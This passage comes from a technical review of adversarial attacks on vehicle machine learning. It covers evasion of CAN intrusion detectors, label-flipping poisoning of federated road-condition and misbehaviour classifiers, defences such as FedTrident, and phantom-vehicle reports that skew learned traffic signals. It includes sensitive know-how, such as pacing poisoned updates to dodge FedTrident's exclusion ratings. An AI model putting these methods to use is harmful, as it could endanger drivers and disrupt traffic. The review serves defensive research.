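Without the weights or the training data, the attacker lost much of the advantage, but the attack still transferred to every detector. The loss might be larger in practice, because Longari and colleagues took both sets of training data from recordings of the same car. CANdito, the most complex network, was the hardest to evade. Changes designed on the surrogate worked slightly better against it than changes designed on CANdito itself, but they were also much larger, averaging 13% of the range of the most altered signal, compared with less than 0.5% for those designed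 on CANdito.

Larger changes are also more likely to spoil the attack. Longari and colleagues found that, in an attack that gradually changes a single signal, the altered frames often closely resembled normal traffic and no longer had the intended effect. In an attack that fills the signals with random values, one algorithm reduced the long LSTM's detection rate from 84% to 24%, but only by moving signals by an average of 76% of their range. Judging the attacks by detection rates alone therefore overstates how often an attacker could both escape detection and do harm.

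Longari and colleagues also report that altered frames were sometimes easier to detect, and suggest that an attacker who knows little about the detector may make an attack more conspicuous. Some of their figures support this. FFNN can't detect replayed frames because each one is a genuine payload, but it flagged up to 4% of them after the attacker had altered them. The largest increases are harder to believe. In an attack that drives a signal to its minimum, detection by the four predicting networks rose by 12 to 17 percentage points even when the average change to the frames rounded to zero. Such small changes should not make frames so much easier to detect, so the paper may have compared the altered frames with a baseline from different test data.

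*Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) tests five detectors on ROAD, a dataset of recordings from a real car on a test bench. The detectors judge each frame separately, using only its eight payload bytes. One is a neural network and the other four use decision trees. The attacker may change each byte, which ranges from 0 to 255, by at most 1 or 5, and designs the changes on a neural network before trying them on the trees.

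The clearest results are for false frames that turn on the reversing light. Changes of up to 5, made by projected gradient descent (PGD), raised the share of these frames that the neural network missed from 11% to 46%. The tree detectors did worse, although the changes were not designed for them. Three of the four tree detectors went from missing about 2% of the frames to missing 93% to 95%, and the fourth, extra trees, went from 2% to 50%. Trees compare a byte with exact thresholds, so a shift of a few units may reverse the result.

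It is less clear that the attack's careful design caused these misses. The fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, with the same budgets, had almost no effect on this data. PGD differs from the iterative version mainly in that it starts from a random change. If the network was so confident that its gradient was close to zero, the random start may have caused most of the misses. Hossain and Moriano don't report a test with only random changes of the same size, which would settle the question.

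The paper also reports that the neural network completely failed to detect frames falsifying the engine's coolant temperature after they were altered to evade it. But the network had missed all 88 of those frames before they were altered, so the result shows that the detector was weak, not that the evasion worked.

All the altered frames obey the CAN format and keep their identifier and length, so a unit on the bus could transmit them. But Hossain and Moriano don't claim that the frames keep their meaning. The altered reversing-light frames might no longer turn on the light, and a receiver might reject frames whose checksum no longer matches. Longari and colleagues come closer to an attack that would work in a car, since they change only meaningful signals and compare the altered signals with the originals. They also prepare sequences in advance, because frames arrive too quickly for lengthy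 calculations, and inject each sequence only when the traffic on the bus is suitable. Their experiments still use recordings, so they don't show how the car's other units would respond.

There is little evidence on defences. Longari and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a detector for in-vehicle Ethernet, a faster network than CAN. The attack reduced the detector's recall to as little as 2%, and training on adversarial examples restored it to nearly the original 98%. An attacker who knew about the retraining could design new examples, and the training would have to cover those as well.

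### Poisoned labels in shared training

An attacker can also weaken a detector while vehicles are training it. Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, studied a network of 100 simulated vehicles, of which 94 had data. Each vehicle trains a neural network on its own safety messages, exchanges the trained network with vehicles in radio range, and averages the networks it receives with its own, all without a central server. After many rounds, what one vehicle's network has learned can reach vehicles it never met.

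The task was to label a message as benign or as part of a flood of messages that overloads the channel. Sharing their networks raised the vehicles' average accuracy to 80.0%, from 68.1% when they trained alone. The attacker then swapped the benign and attack labels in the training data of the vehicles that had been most accurate when training alone.

| Poisoned vehicles | 25% of labels flipped | 50% | 75% | 100% |
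|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.9% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 73.8% |
| 47 | 75.8% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| 70 | 75.4% | 71.7% | 62.3% | 53.1% |

The lowest average accuracy, 0.5314, is close to chance, since a coin toss between two labels would be right half the time, whatever the mix of benign and flooding messages. (Always choosing the more common label could do better, but the paper doesn't give the proportions.) But the vehicles weren't all guessing. The least accurate one was right only 31% of the time, which suggests that its network had learned the flipped labels. An average near 50% can therefore include some detectors that still work and others that are systematically wrong.

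The poisoning spreads through sharing, and Demir and colleagues conclude that the false labels affect vehicles several exchanges away from the poisoned ones. But their averages combine poisoned and unpoisoned vehicles, so they don't show how much accuracy the unpoisoned ones lost.

The attack needs many participants. With 25 fully poisoned vehicles, about a quarter of those with data, average accuracy was still higher than without sharing, and with 47, or half, it was slightly lower. But the attacker doesn't need to know which vehicles are the most accurate. When Demir and colleagues instead chose 70 vehicles by their number of radio links, which an outsider might be able to observe, accuracy fell to 53.6%, almost as far as when they chose the most accurate vehicles.

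A vehicle's owner could realistically make these changes, because the false labels stay on the owner's vehicle and it shares the resulting network through the normal exchange. Controlling 70 of the 94 vehicles is much less realistic. Demir and colleagues did not test any defence, such as limiting the weight given to a neighbour whose network disagrees with the rest.

### False alarms against honest vehicles

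An attacker may want a detector to raise false alarms. On the CAN bus, frequent ones could trigger unnecessary countermeasures or lead a carmaker to turn the detector off. In V2X, false alarms could cause the authority to exclude an honest vehicle.

The CAN detectors resisted attempts to trigger false alarms better than they resisted evasion. Hossain and Moriano altered benign frames to make them look malicious, and at most 1.8% of them raised an alarm. On a bus that carries 2,000 frames a second, a 1.8% rate would mean 36 false alarms a second. Even without an attack, their neural network would raise one or two a second at its overall false-alarm rate. A practical system would have to wait for a pattern of alarms before acting, which would also make it harder for an attacker to provoke a reaction with a few frames.

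False alarms are also a problem for the authority that excludes vehicles. A car sends about ten safety messages a second, so a detector that wrongly flags one message in a thousand would flag every honest car about once every 100 seconds. The authority therefore can't exclude a vehicle after one alarm, and an attacker who wants an honest car excluded has to trigger many.

An attacker can frame an honest car with forged GPS signals, because the car then broadcasts the false positions under its own signature. Since the positions really are false, a more accurate detector would only flag the car sooner. The attacker could also send false accusations to the authority. If the authority requires reports from several vehicles, an attacker with one compromised car could use its pseudonyms to pose as several witnesses, unless the authority can tell that the pseudonyms belong to the same car.

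An attacker could also make the detector flag benign messages as malicious. When Sedar and Kalalas suppressed features, XGBoost's score fell because it flagged many benign samples as malicious. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024), cites an attack on VeReMi detectors that caused many false alarms and many misses. Flipped training labels could also cause false alarms by teaching a network to treat benign messages as attacks, but Demir and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which doesn't separate false alarms from missed attacks.

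These experiments measure only the detector's verdict, so they don't show whether an honest vehicle would lose its certificates. Researchers could test this with F2MD, an existing simulator described in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*. It already includes reports to a misbehaviour authority, so researchers could count how many false reports it takes to exclude an honest car under different rules.

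## Tests of shared training: vehicles that teach a model to call dangerous roads safe

Flipped labels lowered the overall accuracy of the shared misbehaviour detectors in the previous section. An attacker can also use flipped labels to make a road-condition classifier commit one particular mistake, such as classifying a flooded road as dry, while most of its other answers stay correct.

### How a fleet trains the classifier

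Researchers have tested this attack on three classification tasks. The friction task has six labels (dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow and ice), the material task has four (asphalt, concrete, mud and gravel), and the unevenness task has three (smooth, slightly uneven and severely uneven).

In each round of federated training, the server averages the networks that a few vehicles have trained on their own images:

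ωₜ₊₁ = Σᵢ qᵢ · ωᵢ,ₜ  with  qᵢ = nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ

Here ωᵢ,ₜ is the full list of weights that vehicle i returns in round t, nᵢ is the number of images it trained on, and qᵢ is its share of the average. If eight vehicles train on the same number of images, each has a share of one eighth.

The server cannot check nᵢ, the number of images each vehicle claims to have. If one of the eight vehicles claimed ten times as many images as each of the others, its share would rise to 10/17, or 59%. *DEFEND* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) therefore gives every vehicle in a round the same share, whatever it claims.

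The images also need labels, which can come from drivers' feedback or from annotation software in the car. The server can't check these either.

### What a false label does to the shared model

An attacker who relabels their own "water" images as "dry" and otherwise trains normally needs no knowledge of neural networks.

The effect shows most clearly in the network's last layer, which has one output neuron per label. Each neuron computes its label's score as a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers found in the image, and the highest score decides the label. When an honest car trains on a picture of standing water, the program adjusts the weights to raise the "water" score and lower the "dry" score, whereas training on a picture relabelled "dry" adjusts them in the opposite direction.

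Suppose the vehicles' networks differ only in this last layer. For one picture of a flooded road, the margin (the "water" score minus the "dry" score) is 2 in each honest network and −3 in each malicious one. With six honest vehicles and two malicious ones, the averaged network has a margin of (6 × 2 − 2 × 3)/8 = +0.75 and still gives the right label. With four of each, the margin is −0.5 and the label becomes "dry". A less obvious picture, with an honest margin of only 0.8, changes to "dry" with just two malicious vehicles. Adding attackers therefore changes more labels, starting with those of ambiguous pictures.

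### The test with 12 malicious vehicles

Liu and Papadimitratos simulated 40 vehicles, 12 of them malicious, on one computer. The server picked 8 vehicles at random in each of 60 rounds. The images came from a public collection of a million real road images taken from vehicles. The friction task used 58,800 of them for training and 14,550 for testing. Each vehicle received a different mix of labels, as if the cars drove in different places. The researchers trained three compact networks (ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B1 and DeiT-Tiny) and averaged the results over four runs.

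They measured the recall of the attacked class, which is the share of its images (water images, for example) that the model labels correctly. They also measured the attack success rate, which their later papers define as the share of those images that receive the attacker's label. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 without and with the attack.

| Task and false label | Recall of the true class | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
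|---|---|---|---|
| Friction: water labelled dry | 76.74% → 50.77% | 6.40% → 45.59% | 86.03% → 81.95% |
| Material: gravel labelled asphalt | 80.66% → 54.48% | 5.73% → 50.23% | 80.60% → 75.34% |
| Unevenness: severely uneven labelled smooth | 69.24% → 46.74% | 11.49% → 50.34% | 74.30% → 69.14% |

The other two networks were also vulnerable. Recall of the attacked class fell by an average of 23 to 24 percentage points across the three networks in every task.

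EfficientNet-B1 was the only network that the researchers tested with different numbers of attackers. These are its results for water labelled as dry:

| Malicious vehicles | Recall of "water" | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.18% | 3.72% | 87.37% |
| 8 of 40 (20%) | 67.99% | 25.11% | 85.41% |
| 12 of 40 (30%) | 60.13% | 33.16% | 84.35% |
| 16 of 40 (40%) | 54.80% | 48.60% | 83.43% |

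Some of the attack success rates can't be right if they follow that definition. The model can't label one image both "water" and "dry", so recall and attack success should add up to at most 100%. They add up to 103.4% in the last row and 104.7% for gravel in the first table, which the paper doesn't explain. The recall figures are more trustworthy because they fit the changes in overall accuracy. Based on recall, the model can have labelled at most 45.2% of the water images as dry with 16 malicious vehicles.

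### Why overall accuracy hides the harm

If the six friction labels are about equally common in the test, the recall for each counts for about a sixth of overall accuracy. A 26-point fall in recall for "water" should then lower overall accuracy by 26/6 = 4.3 points, and with ResNet-18 it fell by 4.1, so nearly all the damage was in one class. An engineer who checked only overall accuracy would see a model slightly worse than expected, which could have many harmless causes.

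An attack is harder to detect from overall accuracy when the classifier has more labels. In *FedTrident*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) also trained a classifier with 27 labels that combine friction, material and unevenness. The attackers relabelled wet mud as dry, smooth asphalt. With ResNet-18, recall of wet mud fell from 73% to 42%, but overall accuracy fell only from 60.6% to 59.5%.

Label flipping is just as selective on ordinary pictures. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested it on small photographs of animals and vehicles and on pictures of clothing. When the attack lowered recall for one class of photographs by about 6 points, recall for the uninvolved classes changed by at most 0.34 points in total.

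An operator who tests each class separately can easily find the damage, since a recall of 51% for "water" would stand out. This test requires correctly labelled images on the server, including enough of each dangerous surface. It would show that something was wrong with the model, but not which vehicles were responsible.

### Weighting errors by danger

Even recall treats all wrong answers alike, although labelling ice as dry is worse than labelling it as melted snow. Liu and Papadimitratos therefore put the labels in order of danger and weight each error by the distance between the true label i and the predicted label j:

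dᵢⱼ = (e/2)^|i−j|

Here e is Euler's number, about 2.718. A correct answer has weight 1, an error of one step 1.359, and an error of two steps 1.847. Water labelled as dry is two steps off in the order dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow, ice. Ice labelled as dry is five steps off and has a weight of 4.64. If nᵢⱼ is the number of images with true label i and predicted label j, the weighted error is

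Error = 1 − Σᵢ nᵢᵢ / Σᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ

If a model gets 90 of 100 images right, its ordinary error is 10%. Its weighted error is 13.1% if all ten mistakes are one step off (1 − 90/(90 + 13.59)), 17.0% if they are two steps off, and 34.0% if they are five steps off.

The measure uses the absolute distance, so dry road labelled as ice counts as much as ice labelled as dry, even though the first mistake makes a car slow down needlessly and the second may cause a crash. It also treats all steps as equally serious, so confusing wet road with dry counts the same as confusing ice with melted snow.

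The paper reports that the attack raised the weighted error in the friction task by 9.01 points on average, but this figure appears to depend on a misprint. For EfficientNet-B1, the results table gives a weighted error of 37.57% for plain averaging and 24.38% for Krum, a defence explained below. These two values were probably swapped. Krum's overall accuracy was 74.82%, so its ordinary error was 25.18%, and the weighted error can't be smaller than the ordinary one. A value of 24.38% for plain averaging would also fall between the paper's figures of 22.65% for 20% malicious vehicles and 25.48% for 40%. With the values exchanged, the average rise is 4.62 points, about half the published figure.

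### What a wrong label could do to braking

None of these experiments included a moving car, so the following calculation is only an illustration. The distance a car needs to brake to a stop, after the brakes take hold, is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g is 9.81 m/s². Assume that μ is 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on one covered in water. These values are chosen for the example, and real ones vary with the tyres, the surface, the depth of the water and the speed. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car needs about 46 metres on the dry road and 80 metres on the flooded one.

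A car that timed its braking for a dry road would still be moving at 59 km/h (16 m/s) at the point where it should have stopped. With the correct label, it could have slowed to 68 km/h beforehand and still stopped within 46 metres.

Whether this would happen depends on what the car does with the label. If the classifier only warns the driver, a driver who gets no warning still has their own view of the road. If the car chooses its speed from the label, other sensors could correct the error, but Liu and Papadimitratos note that an inertial sensor provides useful data only after the car has reached the hazard. The car could also compare the labels of successive images, which would help against random mistakes but less against a poisoned model, because pictures of the same flooded road look alike and may all get the same wrong label.

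### Robust averaging

The oldest defences replace the average with a calculation that a few extreme values can't distort. The median takes the middle value of each weight across the vehicles, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum uses only one vehicle's network, the one closest to the others.

On road images, these methods gave uneven results. With EfficientNet-B1 and 12 malicious vehicles, the median raised recall for "water" from 60% to 70%. With ResNet-18, the median lowered recall from 51% to 45%, and the trimmed mean made no difference. Krum reduced recall to 40% and overall accuracy from 82% to 71%. Even when Krum picks an honest vehicle, the fleet gets a model whose latest training used only that car's images, so most of the benefit of sharing is lost.

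Because the server picks only 8 vehicles per round, the number of attackers among them varies by chance. When 30% of the group is malicious, the average is 2.4 attackers, but in about 17% of rounds, or 10 of the 60, at least half of the chosen vehicles are malicious. Taking a median is not a reliable defense in those rounds.

Honest vehicles also return different weights. A car from the mountains may return unusual weights for "ice" because few other cars have encountered any, and a method that discards unusual values would discard what that car learned. In Liu and Papadimitratos' later tests with EfficientNet-B1, the attack on plain averaging succeeded for 18.5% of water images when every vehicle had the same mix of labels, and for 33% when the mixes were most uneven.

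FoolsGold and FLAME, two general defences against poisoning, did not solve the problem either. FoolsGold reduces the influence of vehicles whose updates are too similar. FLAME groups the updates, limits their size and adds noise. With ResNet-18, each defence raised the recall of "water" by only two points.

### FLARE

Liu and Papadimitratos designed FLARE around the fact that relabelling water as dry mainly creates a conflict over two output neurons. In each round, the server does the following:

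1. It computes how much each vehicle changed the weights leading into each output neuron.
2. It adds up the size of these changes over all the vehicles and takes the two neurons with the largest totals as the probable true and false labels.
3. It compares the vehicles' changes to those two neurons alone and leaves out the vehicles that a clustering program marks as outliers.
4. It counts how often it has marked each vehicle and excludes a vehicle from later rounds once the count passes a threshold.

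The server also reports excluded vehicles to the certificate authority, which may revoke their credentials.

In earlier work, Tolpegin and colleagues plotted only participants' changes to the neuron for the attacked class. Changes from malicious and honest participants formed separate groups, even when only 2% of participants were malicious. However, all participants had the same mix of pictures, which makes honest updates more alike than they would be in a fleet of vehicles.

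FLARE's results varied by network. It raised the recall of "water" from 60% to 74% with EfficientNet-B1, but only from 51% to 57% with ResNet-18. Without an attack, recall was 80% and 77%, respectively. Across all tasks, FLARE lowered the attack success rate by an average of only 2.23 points relative to the best older method, and the paper describes a "huge gap" between FLARE's results and those without an attack.

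### DEFEND and FedTrident

DEFEND keeps FLARE's search for the two neurons but changes how the server separates the vehicles and how it excludes them. The server fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the updates as two overlapping clusters and estimates the probability that each update belongs to each cluster. Each vehicle has a rating that rises when its update looks clean and falls when it looks poisoned, and the server excludes vehicles whose rating drops too low. The server also tests each new shared model and restores the previous one if recall for the attacked class has fallen too far or the attack success rate has risen too much.

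In tests across six networks and three tasks, Liu and Papadimitratos found that recall with DEFEND under attack was 4.75 points lower than without an attack, and overall accuracy was 3.51 points lower. These results don't support their earlier claim that DEFEND performed as well under attack as a system that wasn't attacked.

FedTrident, the successor, has three stages. To detect the attack, the server considers not only the size of the changes to each output neuron but also how much their directions disagree. For exclusion, the penalty grows each time in a row that a vehicle's update looks poisoned. The third stage, unlearning, is new. It removes the contributions that an excluded vehicle made before the server caught it:

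ω′ = ω − (1/M) Σₜ Δωₐ,ₜ

Here Δωₐ,ₜ is the change that the excluded vehicle a submitted in round t, counted only if the server accepted it, and M is the average number of vehicles accepted in those rounds. For example, if the server accepted three poisoned updates from a car, each in a round with 14 accepted vehicles, it subtracts one fourteenth of their sum.

This correction is approximate because the formula doesn't account for the attack's effect on honest vehicles' updates. Honest vehicles that trained after the first poisoned update started from a model that was already slightly wrong. The effect on their updates should be small if the server catches the attacker early.

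FedTrident's tests used 100 vehicles, 30 of them malicious, with 20 vehicles taking part in each round. The table shows results for EfficientNet-B1 when attackers relabelled water as dry. Weighted accuracy is 1 minus the weighted error.

| Method | Recall of "water" | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 75.68% | 3.40% | 86.08% | 74.18% |
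| Plain averaging | 38.12% | 32.96% | 80.48% | 68.44% |
| Krum | 4.92% | 69.32% | 64.49% | 50.43% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.52% | 27.04% | 81.46% | 69.09% |
| FLAME | 52.36% | 20.96% | 82.56% | 71.32% |
| FLARE | 62.04% | 16.08% | 83.46% | 72.17% |
| DEFEND | 80.40% | 5.40% | 84.43% | 73.14% |
| FedTrident | 84.40% | 3.92% | 84.76% | 75.38% |

All three stages of FedTrident helped. Adding exclusion to detection raised the recall of the attacked class by an average of 11 points across three networks and three tasks, and adding unlearning raised it by almost 5 more. When attackers relabelled water as "wet" for the first 10 rounds and as "dry" for the remaining 50, recall was 79% with FedTrident, 70% with DEFEND and 37% without a defence.

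### Does FedTrident restore normal performance?

Liu and Papadimitratos claim that FedTrident gives the same performance as training without an attack. Their results support this on measures of the attack's effect. Averaged over six networks and three tasks, the attack success rate was 3.44% with FedTrident and 5.23% without an attack, and recall of the attacked class was 81.14% compared with 76.34%. But FedTrident had lower overall accuracy (79.08% compared with 80.30%) and lower weighted accuracy (71.30% compared with 72.51%).

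Oddly, recall of the attacked class is higher after an attack than without one. In the table above, recall of "water" is almost 9 points higher with FedTrident than without an attack, but overall accuracy is 1.3 points lower, so the gain seems to come at the expense of the other classes. If the six labels are equally common, recall of the other five must have fallen by more than 3 points on average. Unlearning might overcorrect, since subtracting an update that pushed the model towards "dry" pushes it towards "water". That can't be the whole reason, because recall was already 81.6% before the researchers added unlearning. The test that rejects a new model when recall of the attacked class drops would also favour that class.

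Some of the lost accuracy may come from the server wrongly rejecting honest vehicles. FedTrident always sorts the updates into two groups and treats the denser one as poisoned, so in a round without attackers it would label a group of honest vehicles malicious. The FLARE paper gave this reason for avoiding methods with a fixed number of groups. The problem should get worse as the defence succeeds, because once the server has excluded every attacker, any vehicle it rejects is honest.

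With the paper's settings, a vehicle starts with a rating of 0.80 and loses 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 for three suspicious updates in a row, which is enough to exclude it. The paper doesn't report how many honest vehicles were excluded this way. That number would be important in a real fleet, especially if exclusion also led the authority to revoke a car's certificates.

An attacker who knew these settings could adapt to them. Each honest-looking update raises a vehicle's rating by 0.05, so a vehicle that submits one poisoned update after every three honest ones would keep its rating. A vehicle that behaved well until its rating reached the maximum of 1.00 could then submit four poisoned updates in a row before being excluded. In both cases, only the detection stage could keep the poisoned updates out of the shared model. The researchers didn't test either strategy. In their tests, all the attackers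 also relabelled the same class in the same way, which makes the poisoned updates similar and easier to group.

An attacker would have reason to wait until late in training, because in the experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues the result depended much more on the last few rounds than on the early ones. A model poisoned only during the first 75 of 200 rounds usually recovered completely. When at least one attacker took part in the final round, recall of the attacked class averaged 12 points lower for the photographs and 24 points lower for the clothing than when none did. An operator could reduce this risk by testing the models from several late rounds and releasing the best one instead of the last.

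In *AntiFLipper* (2025), a defence that was not designed for road images, each participant sends the server one accuracy value, and the server gives less trust to participants whose values keep deviating from the rest. The server doesn't inspect the updates or need labelled images. However, participants report their own values, so an attacker could try to send a more convincing one.

### How many vehicles an attacker would need

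Most of these results assume that 30% of the vehicles are malicious, and neither the FLARE nor the FedTrident paper offers evidence that this is realistic. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, an attacker would need 30,000, and few could recruit that many owners. Malware that spread through a flaw in one manufacturer's software might infect that many cars, but someone who could run programs on all of them could cause harm more directly than by relabelling photographs.

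An attacker needs fewer cars if the server trains the model with a small local group. Liu and Papadimitratos describe their 40 vehicles as the ones the server might select in a city after a sudden change in the weather. In that case, an attacker would need only 12 cars in that city. Vehicles volunteer for the task, so all 12 could offer to take part while many honest cars did not. A single car might also fill several places under different pseudonyms.

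Smaller shares of attackers do much less damage. Tolpegin and colleagues used 50 participants, 5 of whom trained in each round, and had the attackers relabel dogs as cats in one test and shirts as T-shirts in another. The table shows how many percentage points of recall the attacked class lost.

| Malicious participants | Dogs labelled as cats | Shirts labelled as T-shirts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (1 of 50) | 0 | −1 (a slight gain) |
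| 4% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 39.0 |

The loss depends on the pictures as well as the number of attackers, so these figures don't apply directly to roads. They do suggest that one dishonest car in a group of 50 would achieve almost nothing by relabelling alone, while five might have a noticeable effect.

Attackers could do more damage if they took part in training more often than other participants. When Tolpegin and colleagues made malicious participants more likely to be available in the later rounds, recall fell by more than 20 points even though only 10% of participants were malicious. A car left switched on and connected all night could gain the same advantage over cars that are rarely online, unless the server limits how often it picks each vehicle.

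## Simulated intersections: false vehicle reports and signal timing

If a learned signal controller gets its data on an intersection's queues only from V2X reports, anyone who can falsify a report can influence the lights. Researchers have tested this in closed-loop simulations.

### How a learned controller times the lights

Saleh and colleagues simulated a real four-way intersection in Cologne in the traffic simulator SUMO. Their controller repeats three steps every 10 seconds:

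1. It takes the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time in each of the eight lanes and divides them by 40 vehicles and 200 seconds, so that all 16 numbers have a similar scale.
2. A neural network gives each of eight signal phases a probability, and the controller picks the most probable one. No phase gives green to conflicting movements.
3. The controller holds that phase for 10 seconds. If the phase has changed, the first three seconds are yellow, which leaves seven seconds of green.

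During training, the controller also receives a reward after each interval:

r = (W₀ − W₁)/200 + (Q₀ − Q₁)/40

Here W is the sum of the eight waiting times, Q is the total number of queuing vehicles, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the interval. If W falls from 120 to 80 seconds and Q from 14 to 10 vehicles, the reward is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes well-rewarded choices more likely but limits how far each update can change the controller.

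Without an attack, the average waiting time under the learned controller was 5.3 seconds over eight runs with different random traffic, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed-time plan, which repeats the same sequence whatever the traffic. The learned controller does better because it responds to the reported queues. But every vehicle reported during its training was real, so it was never trained to discount a long queue that might be false.

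### An attacker who sees one approach

The attacker knows only the current phase and the traffic on their own approach, and can only add vehicles to its two queues. That is enough to train a surrogate and use it to design false reports:

1. During two ordinary simulation runs, the attacker records the queues and waiting times on their own approach, together with the phase that the controller chose.
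2. They train a small neural network to predict the phase from those records. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a surrogate trained on all 16 numbers.
3. Before each decision, they compute how a longer reported queue would change the surrogate's choice. Ten steps of PGD then make the surrogate less likely to choose the phase it would have chosen from the honest report.
4. After each step, they remove any change that would shorten a queue or exceed the perturbation budget.
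5. They send the altered report to the real controller.

A selfish version of the attack instead makes the surrogate more likely to choose phases that serve the attacker's own approach.

The largest budget in the tests was 0.5 on the scaled queue length, or 0.5 × 40 = 20 phantom vehicles per lane and 40 over the two lanes. Each step of the search can change a queue by three vehicles, so seven steps in the same direction reach the limit. The search is therefore often little more than a choice of whether to report the maximum.

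### More knowledge adds little delay

The table gives the average waiting time in seconds for two budgets. The two white-box results come from a separate set of ten runs.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | 10 phantom vehicles per lane | 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random inflation | Nothing | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Surrogate trained on one approach | Own approach and current phase | 15.4 | 27.2 |
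| Surrogate trained on all approaches | All reports and current phase | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Maximum inflation | Nothing | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| White-box, realisable changes only | Controller's weights | 17.0 | – |
| White-box, any change to any input | Controller's weights | 56.4 | – |

An attacker who always reported the longest allowed queue caused at least as much delay as one with a surrogate model, and about as much as one who knew the controller's weights. The attacker can only make the queues longer, so gradients provide little useful information. Only the unrestricted attacker, who could also change the reports from the other three approaches, caused a much longer delay.

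Saleh and colleagues attribute the weaker result of random inflation to its lack of structure, but the reason may simply be that it adds fewer vehicles. If the random reports are spread evenly between zero and the limit, they add half as many vehicles on average as maximum inflation with the same limit. Random inflation with a limit of 20 would then add about as many vehicles as maximum inflation with a limit of 10. The waits in those two tests were similar (16.2 and 17.5 seconds), so the number of phantom vehicles seems to matter more than how the attacker chooses it.

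Timing the false reports didn't help the attacker either. Under a rule adapted from earlier work by Ren and colleagues, the attacker sends a false report only when the surrogate's choice between phases is close. That happened in about 4% of decisions, and the average wait didn't increase. A different threshold might work better, but the researchers didn't try to find one.

The controller in the table was one of the more vulnerable ones. Across five controllers trained the same way from different random starting points, the surrogate attack with 10 phantom vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. Doubling is therefore a better estimate of the attack's effect at this intersection than the near-tripling in the main results.

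The attack also worked when traffic was 20% lighter or heavier. With 20 phantom vehicles per lane, the wait rose from 2.9 to 20.9 seconds in the lighter traffic and from 8.3 to 26.3 seconds in the heavier traffic.

### Who waits longer

Other drivers experienced nearly all of the added delay. With 10 phantom vehicles per lane, the average wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's approach and rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three. The attacker's approach received 66% of the green time instead of 46%.

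Under attack, the controller chose a new phase in 54% of decisions instead of 82%, so the share of time spent on yellow fell from 25% to 16%. Delay still grew because the controller kept giving green to an approach with few real vehicles.

Saleh and colleagues conclude that the surrogate is mainly useful for letting the attacker choose between disrupting traffic and shortening their own wait, but the evidence is thin because the paper reports no separate results for the two aims. Simple inflation shifted the delay in the same way. Always reporting the maximum gave waits of 2.1 seconds on the attacker's approach and 18.3 seconds on the others. A selfish driver would have done best with random inflation, which cut the wait on their own approach to 1.1 seconds. Who is delayed depends largely on which approach the attacker compromises.

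### Drivers who collude

Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, studied attackers who want to shorten their own journeys. They simulated 493 vehicles on a road network based on Monaco's, with 30 signalised intersections run by a learned controller in which neighbouring signals exchange information. Each of 30 attacking vehicles could claim to be up to ten vehicles as it approached a signal.

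The colluding vehicles had their own neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning to choose how many vehicles to report. Each network received the time, the next intersection, and the number of ordinary and colluding vehicles approaching it. Vehicles near the same intersection also exchanged messages to avoid competing for different phases. The table compares this method with fixed strategies, with results averaged over five randomly chosen groups.

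| Report sent by each colluding vehicle | Colluders' waiting time (s) | Colluders' travel time (s) | Other vehicles' travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle (honest) | 15.3 | 83.3 | 121.8 |
| Always five | 4.6 | 72.5 | 131.2 |
| Random, up to ten | 3.1 | 71.0 | 131.0 |
| Always ten | 2.0 | 69.8 | 134.6 |
| Chosen by the trained networks | 1.2 | 69.1 | 138.1 |

Colluders who always claimed to be ten vehicles saved about 94% as much travel time as they could with trained networks. The crude strategy was also nearly as effective as trained networks at the Cologne intersection.

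The drivers outside the group lost much more time than the colluders gained. With trained networks, each of the 30 colluders saved 14 seconds, or about seven minutes in total. The other 463 vehicles lost an average of 16 seconds, or about two hours in total. The two-hour figure is rough because the loss varied widely between the five groups.

Qu and colleagues suggest that operators could retrain the controller often, since the attackers' networks needed about a thousand simulated episodes to become effective, which might take a year on real roads. Frequent retraining would hinder attackers who rely on trained networks, but not drivers who always claim to be ten vehicles. The researchers also suggest stricter control of certificates, which would work against both, because each phantom vehicle needs an identity that the signal accepts.

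Saleh and colleagues describe a more recent attack, by Liu, Yu, Su and Ma (2025), in which the attacker designs false vehicle trajectories on a surrogate model and injects them across a network of signals. The Cologne study covers only one intersection, so it does not show whether neighbouring signals would contain the delay or spread it.

### I-SIG, a controller without a neural network

False reports can also mislead a signal controller that uses no deep learning. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) attacked the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), a design sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Engineers had tested I-SIG at real intersections in Arizona and California, where it reduced total delay by 26.6%, but Chen, Yin and colleagues ran their attack only in simulation.

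I-SIG estimates when each vehicle will reach the intersection and searches for the signal plan with the least total delay. It uses dynamic programming, an exact method that builds the best long plan from the best shorter ones. The attacker has one vehicle with valid credentials, which may be parked nearby, and can falsify only the position and speed in its messages. A typical plan includes over 100 vehicles, so one false report should make little difference.

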